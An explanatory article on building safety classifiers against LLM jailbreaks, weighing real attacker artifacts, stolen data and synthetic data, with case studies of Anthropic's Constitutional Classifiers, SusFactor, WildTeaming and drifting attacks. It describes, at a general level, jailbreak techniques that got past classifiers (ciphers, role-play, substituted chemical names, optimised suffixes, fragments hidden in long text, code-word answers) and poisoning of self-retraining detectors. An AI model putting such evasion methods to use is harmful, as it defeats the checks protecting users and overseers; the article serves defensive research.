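# Should AI safety teams train defences on real attacker artifacts and stolen data?

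## What counts as an attacker artifact or stolen data, and how do defences use it?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. People regularly get past these refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations written for that purpose. Many companies therefore add a second layer of defence. They use safety classifiers, which are models that label a prompt, an answer or a file as harmful or harmless, so that the company can block it or send it to a reviewer. A classifier learns this distinction from examples, and someone has to decide where to get them.

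Suppose a team must build a classifier for cyberattack requests and has three possible sources of training data. The first is a few thousand conversations that its own service has flagged, some of them real attempts at misuse and many of them false alarms. The second is an archive of a criminal group's private chats that a member leaked and that now circulates online. The third is invented attack requests, which a language model can write quickly and in any quantity.

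The flagged attacks and the chat archive are attacker artifacts, meaning things that an attacker made or used, as is a malware sample. The archive is also stolen data, which is data that someone took or disclosed without the permission of its holder or of the people it concerns. Such data still counts as stolen after it is published. The invented requests are synthetic data, which are examples that a model or a person makes up rather than collects from attacks or ordinary use.

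### Where real material comes from

People volunteer some of this material. Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, and a red team attacks a system to test it for its owner. In a week-long public challenge run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 339 jailbreakers held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). 0DIN, a platform for reporting AI vulnerabilities, runs a standing bounty for jailbreaks of commercial models. People who submit attacks this way know that the company will study them, which settles most questions of consent. The attacks are genuine, but the conditions are a little artificial. Anthropic's participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to build a real weapon would not have.

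A company also has its own logs. Under Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, users choose whether their ordinary chats may be used to improve the models. On a separate ground, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Under *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violations, and keeps the associated safety scores for up to seven. Logs like these are the closest match a team has to the traffic its classifier will receive, but they mostly contain attacks that the existing defences already detected.

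Security researchers capture other material directly from attackers, and it often includes information about victims. They leave decoy machines, called honeypots, exposed on the internet and record what attacks them, or they get into the attackers' own infrastructure. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, describe one group of researchers who gained access to the control servers of a spam botnet (a network of hijacked computers) by contacting the hosting companies. The group obtained the malware's source code and the email addresses of its targets.

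Other material is stolen from third parties. Thomas and colleagues define data of illicit origin as data that someone obtained by exploiting a vulnerability, that its owner disclosed by accident, or that a person with access leaked without authority. The archives they reviewed include password lists from hacked websites, the databases of "booters" (services that knock a victim offline for a fee), and criminal forums, including their private messages.

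Some material is illegal for a team to hold, however the team obtained it. Indecent images of children are the clearest case, since possessing them is an offence in countries including the UK, the US and Germany, generally with no exemption for research.

Being real and being stolen are different properties, though people often confuse them. A jailbreak submitted to a bug bounty is a real attack that nobody stole. A leaked password list is stolen, but ordinary users wrote the passwords, so it contains no examples of attackers' writing. The criminal group's chat archive is both real and stolen. Whether an example is real affects how closely it resembles what the classifier will encounter. If it was stolen, there are people who never agreed to its use, and the theft doesn't guarantee quality. In 2012, for example, an anonymous person scanned the whole internet with a botnet of 420,000 devices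 and published the results. Proxies in front of some devices corrupted part of the scan, and Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers could have run their own scans legally and with better technical validity.

### How a classifier learns from examples

Training starts with examples labelled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. For each example, the classifier outputs *p*, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The training program then computes a penalty, which is −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. This penalty is large when the classifier is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. The program adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to lower the total penalty, then repeats the process.

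This procedure doesn't require a definition of harm. The classifier uses whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples. If every attack involves role-play and no harmless example does, the classifier can separate them by detecting role-play alone. Builders guard against this with hard negatives, which are harmless examples that look like attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on cyberattack requests. Its hard negatives include a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

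That team built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and averages over the tokens. Because the guarded model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the addition at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

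A monitor is any system that watches a model's conversations, actions or internal state while the model is in use and flags what looks dangerous. It can be a classifier, a probe, an ordinary language model with written instructions, or a combination of these. In one of Kramár and colleagues' set-ups, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The pair makes fewer errors than either alone.

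All of these are limited by their examples. A classifier can perform much worse when the data it receives in use differs from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on data that included no very long prompts. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in or around large amounts of computer code.

### Counting the errors

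Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, in *SusFactor*, tested a small jailbreak classifier of that name on 338 successful jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Their results correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 297 | 41 | 338 |
| Harmless prompts | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that get through, here 41 of 338, or 12.1%. Silverstein and colleagues call it the attack success rate, and other papers call it the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, here 9%.

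Both figures depend on the threshold. SusFactor scores each prompt from 0 to 1, and in this test it flagged everything above 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless prompts. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. SusFactor's AUROC was 0.954, so when each of the 338 attacks is paired with each of the 100 harmless prompts, the attack scores higher in roughly 32,200 of the 33,800 pairs.

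AUROC is convenient for comparing classifiers but is a poor guide to whether one is usable. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.946 on the same test, almost the same as SusFactor, but at its default setting it missed 23.7% of attacks and flagged 4% of harmless prompts. The error rates a service can tolerate also depend on how rare attacks are. If a thousand out of a million prompts were attacks, a classifier with the rates in the table would catch about 880 of them and raise about 90,000 false alarms, or about a hundred for every attack caught.

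So teams accept more misses to keep false positives low. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they gave errors on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and errors on hard negatives a weight of 2. A respectable classifier can look much weaker under a tight limit on false positives. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) caught only 43% of its target cases at a 1% false positive rate.

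### Four uses of real material

The obvious use is training, where the real examples help set the classifier's parameters. Training needs more material than any other use, and the team has to keep that material if it wants to retrain.

Seeding needs much less real material, because the team uses a few real examples to guide the generation of many synthetic ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from a single observed jailbreak for each of several attack strategies. They had a language model generate roughly a thousand variants per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of further attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The "observed" jailbreaks came from published attack software, so the experiment only simulated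 a response to live attackers.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a company's production system that is further removed from the attackers' original prompts. The system takes 30 or more examples of a new technique, such as phrasing requests in classical Chinese, and has a language model extract the rewriting rules. It then applies those rules to harmful and harmless requests that the company already holds. The training set for a new technique can therefore include the attackers' style without their actual prompts.

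Setting the threshold is a separate task, and the most important real data for it is harmless. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tuned a jailbreak detector on 183 harmless conversations that a model had written about topics such as cooking and travel. The detector was nearly perfect against these, with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, the AUROC fell to 0.76. The threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones, which is far too many for a usable product. Length explains part of the gap, since most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns and the real ones were longer.

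Even a threshold set on real traffic from one service can flag a different share of messages on another, because their users differ. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set every monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats.

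Finally, testing means running the finished classifier on examples not used to build it. The test examples have to be kept strictly separate, or the test measures what the classifier has memorised. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers and kept only those from people whose work had never been used in classifier training.

A team can accept some of these uses and refuse others. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained mainly on synthetic data, but Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds against WildChat and tested the system with paid red-teamers and on live traffic. The team with the leaked chat archive could likewise avoid training on it but still test whether its classifier recognises the group's requests. This test yields a percentage and puts none of the archive into the product. Somebody still has to hold the archive to run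 the test, and the same is true of seeding.

### Most teams mix real and synthetic data

Some training sets are purely synthetic, or nearly so. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open classifier with a training set of about 1.26 million prompts generated from a written set of rules. Of these, 35% are harmful, and nearly half are harmless prompts deliberately placed close to the boundary with harmful ones. Probes are usually trained on synthetic data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, attributes this to the scarcity of labelled conversations, which are hardest to find for the behaviour a team most wants to catch. Teams usually give a language model a definition of the category and an example or two, then ask for batches of new conversations until they have enough, which for a probe can be tens to hundreds.

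Other projects mix real and synthetic data. Kramár and colleagues combined real user traffic, with personal details removed, with attack prompts curated by security experts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. SusFactor's 68,935 training examples include 3,426 attacks from the 0DIN bounty and 24,996 harmless WildChat conversations, and the rest come from public jailbreak datasets. The distinction between real and synthetic data is also blurry. When Anthropic generates synthetic prompts for its classifiers, it rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks, which attackers or testers invented.

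## How are classifiers built without real attacks?

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers mainly on synthetic data. They guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has described two generations of them in enough detail to follow the process from written rules to error rates on live traffic.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

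*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. Making a fake ID also counts as harmless, because this classifier only has to catch chemical weapons.

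A language model then writes the examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write much of this material. The model writes prompts across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

The next step, augmentation, adds variety to the training set by making altered copies of these examples. A program translates them, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), or rewrites them using a known jailbreak technique, and it can combine these changes. This step uses techniques from real attacks but no transcripts of them. Adding more kinds of alteration generally helped the classifier catch more attacks.

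Anthropic also had a model invent whole attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. Many of these got past the target model's refusals without getting an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifier worse. The team began to filter the attacks and balance them with harmless questions about harmful topics, but even then the two together generally made up less than 2% of the training data. The team left both out of its later chemical-weapons classifier because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories. Invented jailbreaks that don't work add noise to the examples labelled harmful, and a team can't tell how many it has without testing them against a model.

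The harmless examples need as much care as the attacks. Anthropic generated some from its rules for harmless content and added a fixed pool of ordinary material from outside contractors, which included no production data. Sharma and colleagues found that including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold for flagging content, and so misses more attacks.

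Finally, the team trains two classifiers, both starting from a small Claude model. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, and gives a new estimate of *p*, the probability of harm, after every token. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops there. In training, the program adds up the usual penalty over every token, so the output classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its beginning.

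The main attraction of this approach is speed, because a team that finds a weakness can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for anyone to collect and label more attacks.

### How well the first generation worked

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about any classifier that a company could deploy.

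Anthropic's announcement describes a test of an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Adding the classifiers to Claude reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

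The 4.4% figure calls for some caution because the training and test attacks were both synthetic. Sharma and colleagues did set aside 5,681 test prompts that used techniques absent from the training data, but they drew their test techniques from published research, their own red-teaming and standard ways of transforming text. A determined outside attacker could use techniques that none of these sources cover.

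In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, the classifiers held for five days. Then four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. None of these was new, and the classifiers had trained on material similar to the first two. Even when only 4.4% of attacks in a fixed set of prompts succeed, an attacker can still fail for days, find one prompt that works, and then use it every time.

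The average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, and think the mistakes are mostly due to limited capability. That seems plausible, but meanwhile working chemists have legitimate questions refused.

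### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design, in which neither classifier checked the whole exchange. An attacker could scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless text so that the input classifier did not detect it. Or the attacker could have the model answer in code words, so that the output classifier received what looked like a discussion of food flavourings.

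Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, they added a lighter classifier that checks every exchange first and passes on only those that look suspicious. In the final system, this first classifier is a probe. The method for generating synthetic training data stayed much the same throughout, so the gains came mostly from changing the classifiers' inputs and how the team combined the classifiers.

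Paid red-teamers attacked each system. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
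| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the first-generation rate, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if finds arrive at random, there is about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger, because the three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first-generation rate. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the team changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions partway through, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

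Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers. In a footnote about the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no universal jailbreaks for the final system after about 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate for the final system and a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier. The 0.036% refusal rate and 5.4-fold reduction also cited for this work belong to the two-stage system, which has no probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample and a classifier with different rules. When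 the team rebuilt the first-generation design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

### Real conversations set the threshold

Both generations have thresholds set using real conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on real multi-turn conversations from WildChat.

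Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered these conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats collected anonymously. The dataset contains a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Large public records of what people really ask a chatbot, collected with their consent, are rare.

WildChat is also getting old. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later traffic that did not look like conversation, and used only the chats from before September 2024. People have since begun giving models much longer inputs. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues measured an average input of about 19,300 tokens in a sample of Claude.ai traffic,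 while WildChat conversations average two and a half turns.

The thresholds Anthropic set on such data carried over rather well to real use. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues got a far worse result using synthetic harmless conversations, with a threshold that flagged over 90% of real ones. The subject probably helped Anthropic, since few ordinary conversations come close to weapons chemistry. Cyberattacks are harder to classify because so much legitimate programming looks similar.

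The second generation of classifiers also uses real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of the two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. They probably also trained on some red-teamers' exchanges, since they excluded those red-teamers from the test set, but most of the training data is synthetic.

### A nuclear classifier that nobody could test on real data

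Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, had to build a classifier without real data. It was meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency couldn't share classified information with a company, and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations with a government agency.

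NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic and the NNSA repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise.

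In preliminary testing on synthetic data, the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The figures support less than that. Let *h* be the share of test prompts that were concerning. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the rest, so its overall accuracy is

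0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962.

Solving this gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If there were 300, about 219 would be concerning and about 81 harmless.

If the classifier's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)^81, which is still 5% when *f* is 3.6%. So a perfect score on this test can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 4%. At a rate of 3.6%, 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce around 360 false alarms. These figures are inferred from rounded percentages and an approximate total, so the counts may be off by a few, but a somewhat larger test set wouldn't change the result much.

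The calculation also assumes that the harmless test prompts resembled real conversations, which was only partly true. After Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data has trouble capturing.

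The classifier also worked on prompts that weren't written to train or test it. It flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent during routine testing, when they didn't know the company had deployed it. Anthropic reports that the classifier performs well on real traffic overall, but doesn't give the most useful figures, its error rates on that traffic.

### Seeding synthetic attacks from real chats

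Anthropic's method starts with rules and adds known attack techniques later. WildTeaming, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), instead starts by searching real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics, such as wrapping a request in a fictional scene. The researchers found some by hand, then used GPT-4 to find many more.

The method then groups similar tactics into about 5,700 clusters, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). To make a new attack, it picks several tactics and has a language model use all of them to rewrite a plainly harmful request. The new prompt can combine one person's role-play with another person's formatting trick, a combination that perhaps no one has tried.

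The resulting public dataset, WildJailbreak, holds about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Some prompts ask for harmful things directly, and others use the combined tactics. It also has hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in structure or style.

This is an attractive compromise for a team that worries about holding real transcripts. Someone has to read the original chats once, but the training set contains only the tactics, not what any particular user wrote. The weakness is that the tactics come from past chats. Recombining them gives new mixtures, but the set won't include a truly new tactic until somebody uses it and the team mines chats again. WildTeaming is also somewhat wasteful. It combines requests and tactics at random and doesn't learn from which attacks succeeded, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026)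 points out.

### Making synthetic attacks less alike

A language model that writes a thousand attacks tends to write many versions of the same few. *BARRED* (2026), which trains classifiers from only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, names diversity and faithfulness (whether each example deserves its label) as the two basic obstacles to purely synthetic training. Greater diversity makes faithfulness harder to ensure, because labels become less certain as the generator moves further from the obvious cases.

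Some teams use more models to generate examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a classifier project for AI agents, used 74 open models. Each model received a risk definition and wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one a hard negative with similar wording. The project first generated examples without seeds, then made more from seeds, translated them into other languages and checked the results.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* uses three large models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, to write attacks for its training data. It uses several partly for variety and partly because any single model refuses some of the requests, which would leave gaps in the data where that model is most cautious. Anthropic avoids this problem with its helpful-only model, but most teams don't have one.

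Another approach is to train the generator to write texts that differ from its earlier ones. In *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), Liu, Sheng and colleagues first trained a model to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking scenario, using 600 pairs of plain and disguised requests. They then trained six variants of this model in turn. The training converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and penalises a new variant when its lists are close to those of earlier variants. Further penalties keep the texts on topic, so that the model doesn't write nonsense just to be different.

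Liu and colleagues used their synthetic data to train chat models to refuse malicious prompts, not to train a classifier, and the benefit varied a lot by attack. Adding the data to a standard safety dataset for the model Qwen2.5 cut the success rate of one published attack method, GPTFuzzer, from 100% to 10%, but cut that of another, ReNeLLM, only from 100% to 82%. On Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM succeeded 78% of the time when the model was trained on the synthetic data alone, and 30% of the time or less when it was trained on existing safety datasets. These uneven results are consistent with a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their texts may lack the complexity and diversity of real malicious prompts.

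A team can also train a classifier continually on attacks from a generator that keeps evolving, as *DARWIN* (2026) does. Its classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful examples across nine public benchmarks, more than any classifier it was compared with. These benchmarks are fixed, however, so they don't measure how well the classifier would do against people actively trying to beat it.

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) measured whether diversity produces better classifiers. They generated bad answers by steering, which means altering a model's activations while it writes. In the simplest version, they took 128 pairs of bad and good examples, averaged the difference between their activations to get a vector *v*, and added a multiple of it, *λv*, to the model's activations at each step. A larger *λ* pushes the model harder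 towards the bad behaviour. They then replaced the original bad examples in a detector's training data with the steered ones and tested the detector on the original test data.

Stronger steering made the answers more clearly bad, but also more alike. Detectors tended to do best when trained on answers from moderate steering, which were still coherent and varied, rather than on the answers that showed the bad behaviour most clearly. A score that combined success, coherence and diversity predicted the detector's AUROC more consistently than one that left out diversity, though the correlations were moderate. A plausible explanation is that strong steering produces exaggerated examples, and a detector trained on them misses ordinary cases.

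The best steered data beat data made by the simpler method of prompting a model to misbehave on three of the four behaviours tested: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source text. It never did so on toxicity. This comparison favours steering because it sets the best of many steered runs against a single prompted one. Only 41 of the 136 steered set-ups beat prompting.

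None of the four behaviours is a jailbreak, so the lesson about diversity applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. The experiment also measured how close each synthetic source came to the original examples, on the assumption that those were the best training data available. Silverstein and colleagues tested that assumption for jailbreaks by training SusFactor with and without its real attacks from the 0DIN bounty.

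## Do real jailbreaks make a better jailbreak classifier?

Silverstein and colleagues removed the 3,426 bounty attacks from SusFactor's 68,935 training examples to measure their effect. They tested the versions trained with and without these attacks on JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. Without the bounty attacks, the classifier missed 262 of 338 jailbreaks (77.5%) instead of 41 (12.1%), and its AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.733.

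On another benchmark, WildGuardTest, AUROC fell only from 0.878 to 0.800. Silverstein and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to WildJailbreak, the synthetic dataset that supplies most of SusFactor's other attacks, because its prompts come from the same distribution as WildGuardTest's. They conclude that real attacks provide a training signal that synthetic data can't replicate.

That is a very large effect for 5% of a training set, and it would justify paying for real attacks if the explanation were right. But the experiment didn't replace the missing attacks with synthetic ones, so it can't show how well synthetic data would have worked.

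### Most of the extra misses were machine-made attacks

Programs generated all 338 attacks in the test. GCG and DSN state a harmful request in plain words, then add a near-gibberish suffix that a search has optimised to make a particular open model comply. PAIR has a language model keep rewriting the request in fluent English, for instance as a history professor's question about explosives, until the target model answers.

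Silverstein and colleagues give the reduced classifier's miss rate for each method, and 0DIN gives the full classifier's in a summary of the paper. They correspond to these counts:

| Attack method | Prompts | Missed with bounty attacks in training | Missed without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 10 | 69 |
| DSN, optimised on Vicuna | 95 | 12 | 91 |
| DSN, optimised on Llama 2 | 94 | 11 | 80 |
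| PAIR | 69 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 338 | 41 | 262 |

Suffix attacks account for 207 of the 221 extra misses. The bounty attacks include GCG-style suffixes. Removing the bounty attacks leaves 15,513 attacks, of which 15,000 come from WildJailbreak, which consists of plain requests and fluent rewrites. The ablation therefore mostly compares a training set that contains suffix attacks with one that contains few or none. Anyone with an open model and a graphics card can use GCG to generate as many suffix attacks as they like.

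Suffixes aren't especially hard to detect either. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed only 2.1% of the DSN attacks, though it missed about 80% of the PAIR attacks, and there is no sign that it was trained on 0DIN's private data. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing filters against automated jailbreaks and found that nearly every technique was caught by at least one filter. That is a lenient standard, since a service that ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms.

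The PAIR result is better evidence that training on real attacks helps. WildJailbreak already covers fluent jailbreaks, but removing the bounty attacks from the training data still raised the PAIR miss rate from 11.6% to 31.9%. Some of this increase comes from the threshold. Both classifiers flagged prompts that scored above 0.5, but the full classifier flagged 9 of the 100 harmless prompts and the reduced one flagged 1. With a threshold low enough to match the full classifier's false alarm rate, the reduced one would have caught more attacks. The threshold can't explain the fall in AUROC, but 80% of the attacks used to calculate AUROC are suffix attacks.

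Suffixes also seem unlikely to explain the drop on WildGuardTest. It may mean that the bounty attacks contain something useful that WildJailbreak lacks, or only that more attacks of any kind would have helped.

Silverstein and colleagues trained each version once, with the same random seed. Luck is unlikely to explain a 65-point difference, but it could explain part of the difference on 69 PAIR prompts. The training program also sampled the bounty attacks about twice as often as their number would suggest, so they had more influence than a 5% share would normally give them. The reduced classifier may also have learned something from bounty attacks, because both versions started from a model that 0DIN had already tuned to spot duplicate bounty submissions, presumably using submissions. If so, the ablation understates the bounty's contribution.

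0DIN, a Mozilla project, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells these attacks through a subscription, the 0DIN Threat Feed. McBride's launch post for SusFactor, *Mozilla protected your data; now we protect your LLM*, calls synthetic training data "educated guesses about what an attack might look like". A 0DIN product page describes SusFactor as primarily trained on real jailbreaks, although 79% of the attacks in its training data are synthetic WildJailbreak prompts. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and the paper discloses the single run and the degenerate false positive rate, which the marketing omits.

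There are also fewer distinct attacks than training examples. 0DIN's sales page lists 874 verified submissions in total, about one for every four of the 3,426 examples. Many of the examples are therefore presumably variants of the same attack, which resembles seeding.

### Attacks change, and classifiers go out of date

Real attacks may also have the advantage of being current. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using a dataset that covers February to December 2023.

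Most of its attacks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site and estimated each jailbreak's votes day by day. They then simulated ten attacks a day. For half, they chose jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, as a novice might. For the other half, they chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, as someone following the latest tricks might. This gave about 3,000 attacks, and they added 900 hand-checked ones from other sites such as Reddit and Discord. Nearly all of these were templates with a blank for the harmful request, which the team filled from existing datasets. The 19,650 harmless prompts are real WildChat messages. So the jailbreaks are real, but the harmful requests in them come from datasets and most of the timing is simulated.

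A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. To counter this, Piet and colleagues had the detector label each week's prompts, added them to its training set as if the labels were correct, and retrained it for the following week. The table gives miss rates over the whole period at two limits on false positives.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
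|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Recent traffic was valuable even though nobody labelled it. Training on unlabelled traffic works when attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to catch most new ones. The simulation makes that fairly easy because its 3,000 JailbreakChat attacks use only 76 templates, each about 40 times on average. A detector that catches a new template a few times can learn it before the template appears again with a different request.

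The method is less reliable when the detector starts out weak. With only one week of initial human labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, which was worse than not retraining at all. Retraining on human labels still reduced the miss rate to 0.2%. A detector that trains on its own wrong labels can reinforce its mistakes, and attackers who know it retrains this way could try to poison its training data.

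Piet and colleagues also tested their continuously retrained detector on GCG attacks, which the dataset doesn't contain. The detector was trained on jailbreaks that people really wrote, yet it missed 88% of the GCG attacks. SusFactor without its bounty data, trained almost entirely on synthetic attacks, missed 86%. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, neither training set had examples of suffixes, and the one full of authentic jailbreaks left the same gap, so it is hard to see how authenticity could explain SusFactor's gain on suffixes.

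Piet and colleagues built a monitor to catch attacks that look like nothing in the training data by testing what a prompt does. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak and flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The monitor caught 59% of the GCG attacks, and 79% of those that had produced a harmful answer. It did worse than the retrained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks, but a team could use it to find new attacks in its own traffic and add them to the training set.

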